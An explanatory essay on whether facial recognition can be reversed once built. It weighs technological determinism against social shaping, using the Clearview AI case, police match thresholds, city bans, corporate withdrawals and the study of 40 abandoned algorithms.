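# Technological determinism and facial recognition: whether a built technology can be reversed, judged by bans, lawsuits and corporate withdrawals

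## What facial recognition does, and what reversing it would mean

Facial recognition is software that compares an image of a face with stored faces to confirm or find a person's identity. Researchers began work on it in the 1960s, and it became practical on a large scale in the 2010s, when developers adopted neural networks (programs that learn patterns from many examples) and the internet supplied millions of photographs to train them. People now use it to unlock phones and pass through automated passport gates, and police use it to look for suspects. Critics object to its errors, which affect some groups more than others, and to the surveillance it makes possible. Since 2019, cities have banned some uses, courts have ruled against others, and several large companies have left the market or paused sales.

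People disagree about whether such steps can control a technology that already exists. David Leslie (2020), in *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies*, an explainer for the Alan Turing Institute, described a "fatalistic feeling" that once something like facial recognition appears it is "here to stay". Leslie answered that bans, lawsuits, moratoria and corporate retreats were restraining it. San Francisco, Oakland and several other US cities had barred their police from using it, and Portland, Oregon, had barred private companies as well. Axon, a maker of police body cameras, had kept facial recognition out of its products. IBM had left the business, and Microsoft and Amazon had announced moratoria. In Britain the Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live cameras. Leslie called this pattern retrospective anticipation, which means that after a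 technology's harms have appeared, people reopen the question of whether it is justified. Leslie considered this "not optimal", because it is better to ask before anyone builds the technology.

Near the start of the same paper, Leslie seemed to say the opposite, writing that whichever side of the debate one takes, it "would appear" that these systems are here to stay. The examples were phones, passport gates and photo tagging. Leslie then gave three objections to this apparent inevitability. Believing the technology is inevitable leads people to discuss how to fix it and skip the question of whether to have it at all. The technology has also spread unevenly, with some groups bearing the harms while others took the profit and convenience. Finally, the bans and withdrawals showed that its spread was not inevitable.

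The evidence for that last objection was narrower than its conclusion. Most of the retreats concerned police use or sales to police, and none was a sign that phone unlocking or passport gates were being abandoned. All dated from 2019 or 2020, so it was too early to know whether they would last.

### How the software compares faces

The software has three parts, according to the US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024): a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator. The detector finds a face in a picture, usually straightens and crops it, and shrinks it to a small square, sometimes only 112 by 112 pixels, which is too small to show single hairs or pores. The feature extractor, now a neural network, turns the pixels into a list of numbers called a faceprint. (The National Academies prefer "template", because a fingerprint is an image and a faceprint is not.) Developers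 train the network beforehand on photographs of tens of thousands to tens of millions of people, adjusting it until two pictures of one person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. The network can then compute a faceprint for a person it has never processed before.

The comparator takes two faceprints and returns a number, the similarity score. A common method treats each faceprint as an arrow in a space of several hundred dimensions and measures the angle between the arrows. For faceprints x and y the score is s = (x · y) / (|x| |y|), which equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as they diverge. Unlike a password check, the comparison can't require an exact match, because lighting, expression, head position and camera noise vary between photographs of the same face. Somebody therefore has to set a match threshold, the cut-off for how high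 a score counts as a match.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured this effect in the algorithm British police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. Testers ran 3,513 searches for people whose picture was among about 180,000 stored images and 3,914 for people whose picture was not.

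| Match threshold | Person in the database: searches that missed them | Person not in the database: searches that returned someone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

The photographs were good, so results would be worse with blurred street footage. A score of 0.80 from one company's algorithm is also not equivalent to 0.80 from another's. At a threshold of 0.80, searches returned a wrong person for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects.

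British police have had to choose a point on this scale. According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council learned in September 2024 that the technology was biased and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the higher threshold lasted only until the following month. These percentages do not separate correct leads from false ones, so they do not show how many useful leads police lost. They do show that changing one setting, with the same software and photographs, greatly changes how many people become possible suspects.

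### Verification, identification, live and retrospective use

Verification checks one face against one claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. *Facial Recognition Technology*, by Selwyn, Andrejevic and colleagues, points out that the phone cannot work out who else might be holding it. Identification compares one face with many stored faces, perhaps millions, and each extra stored face adds another chance of a false match. It can also be used on people who have not claimed an identity and do not know about the search, which is why most of the bans and lawsuits concern identification.

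Live facial recognition, one of the two main ways police use the technology to identify people, scans passers-by on camera and immediately compares them with a watchlist of wanted or banned people. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, the official guidance for British forces, describes the process. Officers compile the watchlist, and the software turns its photographs into faceprints. The software then detects each face on camera, computes a faceprint and compares it with the list. If the similarity score exceeds a threshold, the system alerts an officer, who decides whether to act. The system should delete everyone else's faceprints almost instantly. The UK Home Office's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) put the chance of a false alert at no worse than 1 in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 images. At that rate, a camera that scanned 60,000 people would wrongly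 flag about ten of them, though the Home Office added that the rate in practice had been far better.

Retrospective facial recognition searches a database after the event, using a face from a photo or recording such as CCTV footage or a social media post. British forces run more than 25,000 of these searches on the Police National Database every month. In an intermediate form, an officer photographs someone on the street and searches immediately from a phone. The College of Policing distinguishes this from live facial recognition because a person chooses the face to search.

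Live recognition is more visible than retrospective searching and draws more of the protest, but it is less widespread. In March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using it, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, and the government was planning a national rollout. A rule against live cameras would not affect retrospective searches.

### Determinism and fatalism

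Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and drives social change. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traced the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill gives you a society with the industrial capitalist.

Soft determinism is the view that technologies push societies in likely directions without fixing the outcome. EBSCO's *Technological determinism* contrasts it with hard determinism, the view that technology is an independent force that nobody controls. The economist Robert Heilbroner started from a position similar to soft determinism. In *Do Machines Make History?*, he thought it obvious that machines make history in some sense and equally clear that they do not make all of it.

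Fatalism is the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. In everyday speech the word means resignation to something that seems inevitable, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*, philosophers usually mean the view that nobody ever has the power to act differently from how they in fact act. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, found the idea that human choice has no influence on the future "barely coherent" on the face of it, and suspected that it merely expresses resigned acceptance.

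People often confuse determinism in general with fatalism, but the two differ on whether human decisions have effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines determinism as the view that the state of the world at one time fixes what follows as a matter of natural law. On this view, human decisions are among the causes. A city council's vote to ban facial recognition may have causes that go back decades and still lead the police to switch off the software. A fatalist denies that the vote makes any difference.

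The technological determinist makes a narrower claim than either, that the pressures behind the technology will tend to defeat the council. If a ban held permanently in one town, it would refute fatalism about that town. It would also count against hard technological determinism, but hardly against the soft version. Leslie wrote that a sense of technological determinism often leads to the fatalistic feeling. That link is psychological, because technological determinism does not entail fatalism.

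### Five meanings of reversal

A reversal is a decision to stop using, stop selling, delete or ban a technology that is already in use or on sale. People who demand a reversal often mean something different by it than people who call it impossible.

An organisation can stop using the software. This is the simplest step and the easiest to undo, because the cameras, licences and stored photographs may all stay in place.

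A company can stop selling facial recognition, as IBM did, but its rivals can still sell to the same customers. A customer who already has a working copy may be able to keep running it.

A company or agency can delete its faceprints, but anyone who keeps the photographs can compute them again. The National Academies put the time for that at between a tenth of a second and several seconds per face on one server processor. Clearview AI, a firm that sells face searches to police, had by Leslie's account gathered three billion face images by 2020. At the faster speed, a thousand processors could rebuild the faceprints for all of them in under four days. Deleting the faceprints also leaves the trained network intact, so it can still compute faceprints from new photographs.

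A legislature or a court can forbid a use of facial recognition. The law binds even people who would never have stopped voluntarily, but only within its territory and only until somebody amends it. Jacksons, a chain of petrol-station shops in Portland, had been scanning customers at night and unlocking the door only for those not on its list of shoplifters and troublemakers. Portland's ban forced it to wind the system down.

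Finally, a society could lose the know-how, so that nobody could build the software any more. Only this would be un-invention, and no one has attempted it. Selwyn and colleagues report that proponents of facial recognition argue it is impossible to "dis-invent" the technology, and on that narrow point the proponents are right. One leading method, ArcFace, appeared in a 2019 paper, its code is in a public repository, and other researchers had cited the paper more than 5,600 times by the time of the National Academies' study.

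Even the harshest critics do not ask for facial recognition to be un-invented, however. Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger want a ban. Luke Stark, who calls it the plutonium of AI, wants to shut down all but the most tightly controlled applications, much as states restrict plutonium although physicists still know how to make it. Proponents also argue that the technology is too embedded in digital systems, and too profitable, for its makers and users to give up. Unlike the argument that it cannot be un-invented, these arguments do count against the four kinds of reversal that people have tried.

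### Three tests

An announced reversal may change a great deal or almost nothing, and three questions help to tell which.

The first is whether the searches, sales or storage stopped in practice. A company with almost no police customers gives up little by announcing a moratorium on police sales, and a police force can keep searching after a ban if nobody checks.

Another test of a reversal is whether it lasted. The higher threshold on the Police National Database took effect at once but was gone within weeks. South Wales Police lost the court case that Leslie cited, but was using live facial recognition again by the time of the Home Office's 2025 factsheet.

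The remaining question is whether the use moved to another agency, company, place or tool, which is usually called displacement. Strictly, displacement requires that the ban caused some use elsewhere that would not otherwise have happened. Leslie gives a possible early example. Blue Line Technology, the vendor behind the Jacksons system, was marketing the same product to housing complexes, hospitals, banks and schools across the United States, with an added option for businesses to share their watchlists. This is limited evidence of displacement, because the company might have pursued those customers even without Portland's ban. Displacement may also be partial, and a city whose police send a few searches to a neighbouring force has still cut the number they run. This is the hardest of the three questions to answer, because vendors and police forces rarely publish full records of who searches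 for whom.

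## The view that facial recognition will spread whatever societies decide

The better versions of the view that facial recognition will spread regardless of bans hold that pressures on the people who build, buy and use it will outlast any decision to refuse it. Few people who hold the view believe that machines have a will of their own. A theory based on such pressures has to explain why inventions arrive when they do, and why people who dislike an invention end up adopting it anyway.

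### Why inventions arrive when they do

Heilbroner argued in 1967 that the technology of production develops in a roughly fixed order, so a society can't reach the steam-mill before the hand-mill, or nuclear power before electricity. He noted that separate inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, and that most advances are small steps beyond what already exists. He also thought scientists could predict in general terms what would be possible in 25 or 50 years. He explained the order by saying that inventors can't use knowledge nobody has yet, or build what the industry of their day can't make. Hero of Alexandria built a steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy. An economical one wasn't possible until metalworkers could cast large iron cylinders accurately.

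The slow start of facial recognition fits this account fairly well, because for decades developers lacked the computing power and photographs they needed. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who then directed frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described the same pattern in AI generally in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Researchers understood the basic method for training neural networks long before it had much effect, because computing cost too much. Once computing is cheap, any doctoral student can experiment, so a breakthrough is unlikely to take much longer.

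Heilbroner's argument explains the arrival of a technology much better than its use. He thought the general level of technology might follow its own path, while social influences shaped where it was applied. Manufacturing with interchangeable parts, for example, began in France and then independently in England, but did not catch on in either country for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in the United States, largely because the government supported it. He also tied technological determinism to a particular period, in which technical change was rapid and the agencies for controlling it were "still rudimentary". If so, better agencies would weaken technological determinism.

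The French sociologist Jacques Ellul went further in *The Technological Society*, first published in French in 1954, claiming that within a given civilisation "technical progress is irreversible". This was his first law of self-augmentation, his term for how technique grows. He used "technique" to mean every method that people choose for its efficiency, including methods of administration, propaganda and policing as well as machines. In his account, thousands of people make small improvements, each improvement makes others possible, and the problems technique causes call for more technique. For instance, kitchen waste-disposal units polluted rivers, so engineers had to find new ways of purifying the water.

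Ellul's examples included police databases. In 1951 the French police had a punched-card index that investigators could search by any element of a crime, such as the hour or the weapon. They also kept "suspect files" on anyone they had ever suspected, even if no legal proceedings followed. Ellul doubted that the public could refuse the police such improvements, because people want order even when they are hostile to the police.

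Ellul claimed that techniques as a whole progress without limit, but he expressly did not claim this of any particular technique. In his account, people can abandon a technique that turns out to have bad effects, but they will replace it with another that they choose for its efficiency. The police could therefore give up facial recognition without contradicting his theory, which predicts that they would then identify people by some other efficient means, such as their phones or the way they walk. That could count as a success for a campaigner who objects to face scanning in particular, but not for one who objects to mass surveillance.

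### Three senses of determinism

In a 1990 paper on whether Marx was a technological determinist, the political scientist Bruce Bimber separated three claims that people call technological determinism. The norm-based claim is that a society has come to value efficiency and productivity so highly that technical standards settle its decisions. The unintended consequences claim is that technologies have effects that nobody foresees or controls. The nomological claim (from the Greek word for law) is that the existing state of technology and the laws of nature allow only one future, whatever people want.

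Only the nomological claim is strictly determinist. For Bimber, a theory is determinist only if it holds that earlier conditions and laws of nature determine what happens, and technological only if it holds that technology is what determines it. The norm-based claim makes the outcome depend on what people value, which can change. Unintended consequences show that nobody controls the outcome, but not that only one outcome is possible. Wars and tax laws also have unintended consequences, so they are not peculiar to technology.

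Ellul's book contains both norm-based and nomological passages. He writes in one place that modern people are so enthusiastic about technique that all of them work to advance it, and in another that the previous technical situation alone determines the next. One town's lasting ban on facial recognition could refute the second claim, which is a strict law, but the first could survive because the town might have unusual values.

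### Competition as the mechanism

Dafoe developed a different explanation in a doctoral thesis and a paper that came out of it, one that doesn't require technology to have a will or everyone to admire efficiency. As Dafoe restated it to 80,000 Hours, many groups are free to ignore a new technology until one group uses it to gain an advantage, such as more money or a stronger army. That group can then put pressure on the others, who either adopt the technology or lose resources to that group. Eventually most of the surviving groups use it, including some that would have preferred a world without it. Historians who reject determinism often say that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

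How quickly competition spreads a technology depends on the size of the advantage it gives. Suppose that a technology's users make up 1% of a field, and that the ratio of their size to everyone else's grows by 5% a year. They would need about 94 years to make up half the field. If the ratio grew by 20% a year, they would need about 25. If the technology brings no advantage, their share stays the same, and if fines or lost customers make it a handicap, their share shrinks. Laws therefore help determine which groups competition favours.

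Governments and companies can imagine what a rival might do to them and adopt a technology before they suffer a defeat or go bankrupt. This makes the theory more plausible, because real conquests and bankruptcies are rare. It also makes the theory harder to test, since a decision made under competitive pressure can look exactly like one made from fashion or ideology.

Dafoe's main historical case is Japan. By Dafoe's account, the Tokugawa government gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot the craft. (Some historians think Japan kept many more guns than this implies.) The arrangement lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. After about 15 years of upheaval, Japan modernised rapidly. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that Japan could hold out so long only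 because it was an island and difficult to invade.

British electricity is a milder example. The historian Thomas Hughes argued that small local power stations suited British ideas of local democracy. They lasted until around the Second World War, when they became too expensive and Britain moved towards a national grid.

Dafoe noted that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, which can weaken this kind of selection, although national-security arguments still influence domestic politics. Dafoe also argued that the theory is worth taking seriously because reformers have limited energy and should spend it where the effects will last, not where the wider system will push back just as hard.

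### Supply and demand for face searches

The components of facial recognition are easy to obtain. Almost everyone carries a camera, and shops and streets are full of them. Anyone can download ArcFace, the leading method described earlier, and people have posted billions of photographs of faces on public websites. One supplier's refusal to sell the technology therefore does little to reduce its availability.

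Demand is also strong. LBC reported that the British government's plans from January 2026 would increase the number of live facial recognition vans from 10 to 50 and make them available to every force in England and Wales. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, promised record investment, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes High Court ruling on Live Facial Recognition in London*. Shops want to recognise known thieves, as Jacksons did in Portland, and border agencies want shorter queues and fewer impostors.

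Of these users, shops come closest to Dafoe's model of competition, because a chain that uses facial recognition to reduce theft can undercut its rivals. But shops mostly compete with others nearby, so a city-wide ban that covers all of them removes this advantage without leaving those that comply at a disadvantage.

Competition between states is harder to escape, because no legislature can bind them all. The United States requires visitors under its visa-waiver programme to carry passports with a chip that holds a digital photograph. Governments that wanted visa-free travel for their citizens had to issue such passports, whether or not they approved of them. That is close to the mechanism Dafoe describes, although it spread the means of verifying travellers' identities at borders, not the scanning of crowds.

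Police forces fit the model least well. If London's police gave up live facial recognition, no rival force would replace them. The pressure on police forces comes from budgets, crime figures and comparisons with other forces, and politicians can decide how much weight to give each.

### How Clearview came to be built

Clearview AI is the strongest example for the inevitability view, because it built a kind of tool that larger companies had already declined to release. In 2011 Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said that a facial recognition tool was the only technology Google had built and then decided to withhold, because people might misuse it. By early 2017, Facebook engineers had a working device, a phone on the brim of a baseball cap that spoke the names of people in front of it. Facebook didn't release it either, according to Kashmir Hill, the *New York Times* reporter who brought Clearview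 to public attention.

Hill's January 2020 article described how a few people did what those companies would not. Hoan Ton-That, an Australian programmer, had made an app that put Donald Trump's hair on users' photographs. In 2016 he met Richard Schwartz, a former aide to the New York mayor Rudy Giuliani, and they went into business together. One engineer wrote a program to collect pictures of faces from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and many other sites, although the sites' rules forbade it. Another improved a face-matching algorithm based on published academic papers. The investor Peter Thiel put in $200,000.

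By the end of 2017 the tool worked, but the founders weren't sure who would buy it. They considered using it to vet babysitters, provide security in building lobbies, or help hotels greet guests by name. Eventually they offered free trials to police officers. The company said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it in the year to January 2020.

The episode fits Heilbroner's observation about simultaneous invention. In 2016 the Russian company NtechLab launched FindFace, which matched photographs of strangers to profiles on the social network VKontakte. PimEyes, a face-search site open to the public, began in Poland in 2017. If Ton-That had never met Schwartz, somebody else would very probably have sold a similar product.

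Clearview's case fits Dafoe's mechanism less neatly. Clearview did not take Google's or Facebook's customers, so its success put little pressure on either company to copy it. Google and Facebook's restraint did not stop face search from being built, but it did mean that two companies with billions of users weren't offering it to all of them. Clearview's founders also built the product before looking for buyers, so police demand did not prompt it.

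Clearview also depended on conditions that other people could have changed. Websites prohibited mass copying but had not stopped it, and police departments let officers try the service without public scrutiny. Regulators and courts have since acted against the company. Heilbroner's remark about rudimentary agencies of control describes Clearview's case better than any law of technical progress does.

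### Two statements of inevitability

David Scalzo, an early investor in Clearview, told Hill that laws have to determine what is legal but that "you can't ban technology", even if that might lead to a dystopian future. These claims are compatible only if "technology" means the capability itself, because a law can forbid a company to sell face searches, which is what most people mean by a ban.

Sir Mark Rowley, the commissioner of London's Metropolitan Police, gave the police version of this view in April 2026, after the High Court rejected a challenge to the force's policy on live facial recognition. "The question is no longer whether we should use Live Facial Recognition," he said in the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, but why the police would choose not to. This is a norm-based argument, in Bimber's sense, that because the tool works, anyone who would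 leave it unused has to explain why.

The ruling did not settle that question. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues noted in a commentary on the case that the judges said they were concerned only with the legal issues put to them, which were about the force's September 2024 policy. A court can find that the police may use a technology without finding that they should. Rowley also urged the government and Parliament to enable such tools and not to over-regulate them, which suggests he thought their decisions would make a difference.

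Rowley's figures are evidence that the system is useful, but they don't measure its advantage over other policing methods, which the competition argument depends on. The Metropolitan Police counted more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024. It also counted 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in the previous year, or about one in 250,000. It did not estimate how many of the arrests would have happened without the system, or how many the same staff and money would have produced if used differently.

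### What the argument establishes and what would refute it

The case for inevitability is strong when it concerns the capability. Japan's rulers, by Dafoe's account, gathered their gunmakers, but nobody could gather everyone who has a copy of a public face-matching program. This part of the argument would fail only if competent engineers tried to build a working system and could not, and there is no reason to expect that.

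The argument is much weaker for any particular use of the technology. Police can't scan a shopping street every week without a budget, officers, vans, a watchlist and permission, and a legislature can withhold most of these. A determined individual may still run a face search at home, but a ban on police use doesn't cover that, so such searches don't show that the ban has failed.

Believers can defend the view against almost any evidence by saying that a reversal hasn't ended yet. Japan's reversal, by Dafoe's account, lasted about two centuries, and believers count it as support for the theory because it ended, even though the decision held for people's entire lives. A fair test therefore needs a time limit. Ten years seems reasonable, since it is long enough for several changes of government.

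The strongest evidence against the view would be a lasting ban in a place where the police had wanted facial recognition and neighbouring forces kept using it, provided that its use did not move elsewhere. A ban in a town whose police never wanted the technology proves very little. Dafoe's mechanism, in which competition selects for technologies that give an advantage, would be especially doubtful if forces without facial recognition solved as many crimes, at similar cost, as comparable forces that had it. Repeals that followed rising crime or a neighbour's better results would support the view. A repeal that followed only a change of party would support it less, because elections reverse all kinds of policies that have nothing to do with technology.

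## The view that societies choose their technologies and can withdraw them

Social shaping is the view that social groups, laws and interests determine which technologies take hold and in what form. Its supporters can accept Heilbroner's point that inventors depend on earlier inventions, but they deny that this determines which of the possible machines a society ends up with. If people chose a technology, they may also be able to give it up, but this needs separate evidence.

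### How one version of a machine wins

The classic case is the bicycle, which Pinch and Bijker (1984) discuss in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*. The paper borrows its method from sociologists of science, who used the same kinds of explanation for true and false beliefs. By this method, the existence of X-rays is not enough to explain why physicists accepted them, since physicists also accepted N-rays, which turned out not to exist. Similarly, a machine's design can't be said to have succeeded because it worked, since people may disagree about what counts as working.

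In the late nineteenth century many kinds of bicycle competed. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* recounts that some people saw the high-wheeled bicycle, whose rider sat above a huge front wheel, as a "macho machine", while others saw it as dangerous. Pinch and Bijker called this interpretative flexibility, meaning that different groups understand the same object differently and so want different things from the next model.

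The disagreement ends in what they called closure. According to *The Social Construction of Technology*, designers stop changing a product when the relevant groups accept that it works for them, whether or not it objectively works. This can happen because a maker declares a problem solved and people believe it, or because the problem changes. Dunlop thought the air tyre was the best cure for vibration, but few people liked it, and racing cyclists did not mind vibration. UMSL's course notes, *The Social Construction*, explain that the tyre won the cyclists over because it also made bicycles faster.

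People can disagree about facial recognition in the same way. A police officer may see a camera van as a way to find wanted people, while a passer-by may see it as a search without consent. When Sir Mark Rowley declared that the question was no longer whether to use live facial recognition, he was attempting the first kind of closure. Treating every objection as a complaint about accuracy is an example of the second. A better algorithm may satisfy someone who objected to biased errors, but not someone who objected to being scanned.

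Interpretation has limits, though, because a system's error rates do not depend on what people think of it. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the police algorithm returned a wrong person far more often for Black subjects than for white ones. Social groups decide how much error to accept and from whom.

*The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* also questions whether the theory deals adequately with conflict between groups. This objection is more serious for facial recognition than for bicycles. People who disliked the high-wheeler could refuse to buy one, but people usually don't know when police search a database that contains their faces. Police, ministers and vendors can therefore reach closure among themselves.

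Social shaping also does not imply that societies will choose well. *Ethical Issues* summarizes the theory's core idea as "things could have been otherwise", but notes that it provides no general standard for judging which technologies are ethical. The British government's plan to roll out live facial recognition is a social choice, just as a ban would be.

The wider evidence on what drives invention was also inconclusive when Pinch and Bijker reviewed it, and they warned against drawing firm conclusions from two conflicting studies. Project Hindsight, which the US Defense Department funded, found that most technological growth came from engineering and projects with a definite mission, rather than from pure science. If so, the people who set the missions have considerable influence. Project TRACES, which the National Science Foundation funded in response, found that most technological growth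 came from basic research.

### Determinism as a belief that people act on

Researchers have long criticised determinism as a theory. According to *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, critics have called the determinist picture of technical change in Ellul and other writers empirically inadequate. Sally Wyatt, a scholar of science and technology, argued in *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008) that people outside the field still believed in determinism despite such criticism, so her colleagues could not just despair of it and carry on with subtler analyses.

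Belief in technological determinism affects who takes responsibility for technology. *What three (or more) quotes capture the critical import of the text?* (STS Infrastructures, 2019) includes Wyatt's complaint that determinism "absolves us from responsibility for the technologies we make and use". Leonardi and Jackson (2004) observed leaders of high-tech companies avoiding responsibility for their decisions by telling the public that technology had made those decisions inevitable.

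The same assumption can narrow debate among people who worry about technology. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, found that technology companies' ethics programmes tend to treat artificial intelligence as inevitable, leaving only the question of how to build it better. In Green's account, the most notable improvements came from collective action by activists, technology workers, journalists and scholars. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026), a paper about information retrieval, the field behind search engines, describes the belief as still dominant in computing.

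None of this shows the belief is false. A manager who says competition leaves no choice may be making an excuse, or may be right in the way Dafoe's theory predicts. Telling which requires looking at what happened to organisations that refused.

### Asking the question after the harm

Leslie's retrospective anticipation applies social shaping to a technology already in use. Leslie argues that reckless companies such as Clearview, and the agencies that bought from them, seemed to have prevented people from questioning the technology before it spread, but that people could still question it afterwards. Such questioning differs from repairing a faulty product, because people who repair a product assume that it should exist.

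Leslie argued that the process can restore people's say over technology if it is led by communities, deliberative and democratic. A city council's ban after public hearings meets these conditions better than a company's private decision to pause sales, which the company can also reverse privately.

Leslie also separated the question of whether to allow facial recognition at all from the question of how to handle systems already running. For those systems, Leslie wanted mandatory transparency and records that would let outsiders trace a system from the collection of its photographs to its use. Someone who wants a ban can therefore consistently support stricter rules in the meantime.

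The process is "not optimal" because somebody has to be harmed first. It can take years even after a warning, as it did in Detroit. In 2017 the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups warned that the city's planned system would probably produce more false matches for minorities. A senior officer replied that police would use it only to investigate violent crime. In July 2019 Detroit police arrested Michael Oliver for larceny after a false match and held him for two and a half days. In January 2020 they arrested Robert Williams over a theft from a boutique, again after a false match, and held him for thirty hours. Prosecutors eventually dropped both cases.

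Retrospective anticipation also works best on harms that people can see. Williams could show that he was not the man in the video, but when people stay away from a protest because of the cameras, no court case follows and the absences are hard to count.

### Forty campaigns against algorithms

Leslie relied on a handful of recent examples, while Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) looked at a much wider range in *The Fall of an Algorithm*. They defined abandonment as a decision by people with authority over an algorithm to stop developing, deploying or using it because of its actual or potential harms. They included algorithms that organisations dropped before deployment, although these cases are not strictly reversals.

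The researchers began with cases they knew from academic work and searched the web for more. They then reviewed every incident posted before January 2024 in three databases of harmful algorithms, one of them devoted to Latin America, and consulted academics and a group that campaigns against surveillance. Because most cases were American or European, they also searched for cases elsewhere. They selected 40 cases that covered different fields and had enough public documentation for them to reconstruct a timeline, and stopped adding cases when new ones no longer revealed new themes. Sixteen of the campaigns took place outside the United States, and 11 of the 40 cases concerned facial recognition.

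Of the 40 algorithms, 24 had been abandoned, most of them by the owner's choice, and 16 were still in use. Johnson and colleagues divided the campaigns into six phases, which could overlap, repeat or be missing:

- **Discovery:** The public learns that an algorithm exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh tried out software for predicting crime for more than a year before residents found out.
- **Diagnosis:** Critics investigate. In Missouri, home-care nurses filled in assessments for 1,200 patients so that researchers could estimate what a proposed algorithm would do to their care.
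- **Dissemination:** Critics publicise what they have found. Oregon decided to drop a tool for screening child-welfare calls two weeks after an Associated Press story, although the pilot had run for four years.
- **Dialogue:** Owners respond, often by denying the harm, and supporters may join in. In the United States, police unions lobbied against bans on facial recognition.
- **Decision:** The owner keeps the algorithm, repairs it or abandons it, or a court or legislature forces the owner to stop.
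- **Death:** The owner winds the algorithm down. Most owners did not reconsider past decisions the algorithm had influenced, and few paid compensation.

The researchers also identified seven factors that affected whether an algorithm was abandoned, and how quickly.

| Factor | Easier to abandon | Harder to abandon |
|---|---|---|
| Who encounters it | Consumers who use it themselves | People who may not know an organisation is using it on them |
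| Stated purpose | Clear enough for critics to challenge | Vague or unpublished |
| Dependence | Stand-alone product, such as a chatbot | Part of a larger system, such as benefit decisions |
| Public notice | Owner announces it before use | Public learns of it months or years later |
| Access | Outsiders can test it | Only the owner can run it |
| Criticism | Widely shared or reported | Handled in private |
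| Law | Legislators willing to pass an explicit ban | Critics must rely on existing law in court |

Judged by most of these rows, police facial recognition should be among the harder technologies to withdraw. Its errors fall on people other than the officers who use it, and outsiders rarely have access to the system or the watchlist. A lasting ban on it would therefore be better evidence for social shaping than the end of an unpopular app.

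The speed of withdrawal could vary widely. An American eating-disorders charity launched Tessa, a chatbot, in February 2022 and closed it in May 2023, two days after an activist posted examples of the chatbot's harmful advice. Pittsburgh's crime-prediction pilot began in February 2017 and became public in October 2018. The city said in June 2020 that the pilot had ended, and it banned such software that September.

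In every case in the study where people used existing law to force an owner to stop using a technology, the process took several years. In Idaho, lawyers for disabled people whose care budgets an algorithm had cut spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time. Johnson and colleagues concluded that passing an explicit ban takes far less time and money. Their comparison probably makes legislation look faster and cheaper than it usually is, because it is easiest to measure where a council was already willing to act. Their example, the ban in Somerville, Massachusetts, passed by 11 votes to none, and they present it as a model for acting before a technology is in use. A legislature that police unions are lobbying may take years to vote on a ban, or may never do so.

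The study is better evidence that abandonment happens in many fields and countries than of how often it happens. Its 24 abandonments among 40 cases do not mean that 60% of campaigns succeed, because the researchers chose cases that were varied and well documented, not a random sample. They would have missed many campaigns that left no public trace and some documented only in languages other than English. They also counted a product as abandoned if at least one user had dropped it, even if dozens of others kept it.

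The timelines also can't show why owners dropped their systems. Chatbots differ from benefit systems in who uses them, how much else depends on them and how easily outsiders can test them, so it is hard to say which difference led owners to drop chatbots sooner. Few owners publicly explained their decisions, and Johnson and colleagues suspected that some had unstated reasons, such as cost.

Abandoned algorithms often reappeared elsewhere. PredPol, which sold software for predicting where crime would occur, lost the Los Angeles police as a customer after about nine years. A month later it renamed itself Geolitica and replaced the slogan "The Predictive Policing Company" with "Data-Driven Community Policing". Palo Alto also dropped the product, but public records showed that PredPol still had contracts with dozens of American cities, many of which it had not disclosed. In 2023 SoundThinking,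 which makes the gunshot-detection system ShotSpotter, bought intellectual property from Geolitica and kept maintaining versions of the software.

This is weaker evidence of displacement than it first appears, since these facts don't show that other cities signed up because Los Angeles or Palo Alto left. The case does show that one customer's withdrawal barely limits the vendor. PredPol still counts among the 24 under Johnson and colleagues' rule.

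### Older cases of restraint

Supporters of social shaping also cite Dafoe's main example, the story of Japan giving up guns, which Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made famous. Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and within decades Japanese armies were using thousands of them. In Perrin's account, the samurai went back to the sword under the Tokugawa rulers. Perrin had nuclear weapons in mind and offered Japan as proof that a society can give up a technology it has adopted.

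Other historians dispute much of this. David Howell showed in 2009 that guns remained common in the Tokugawa countryside, where farmers used them to drive off boar and deer. The long peace after the civil wars also explains much of the decline in military use, since armies that aren't fighting need few new weapons. On this reading, Japan kept the gun but stopped using it mainly for war and allowed it for farming under official control.

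That corrected version resembles the case of facial recognition more closely than Perrin's does. A country could likewise stop police from scanning streets while people went on unlocking their phones with their faces. The two cases differ in supply, since gunsmiths were far easier to supervise than people who download software.

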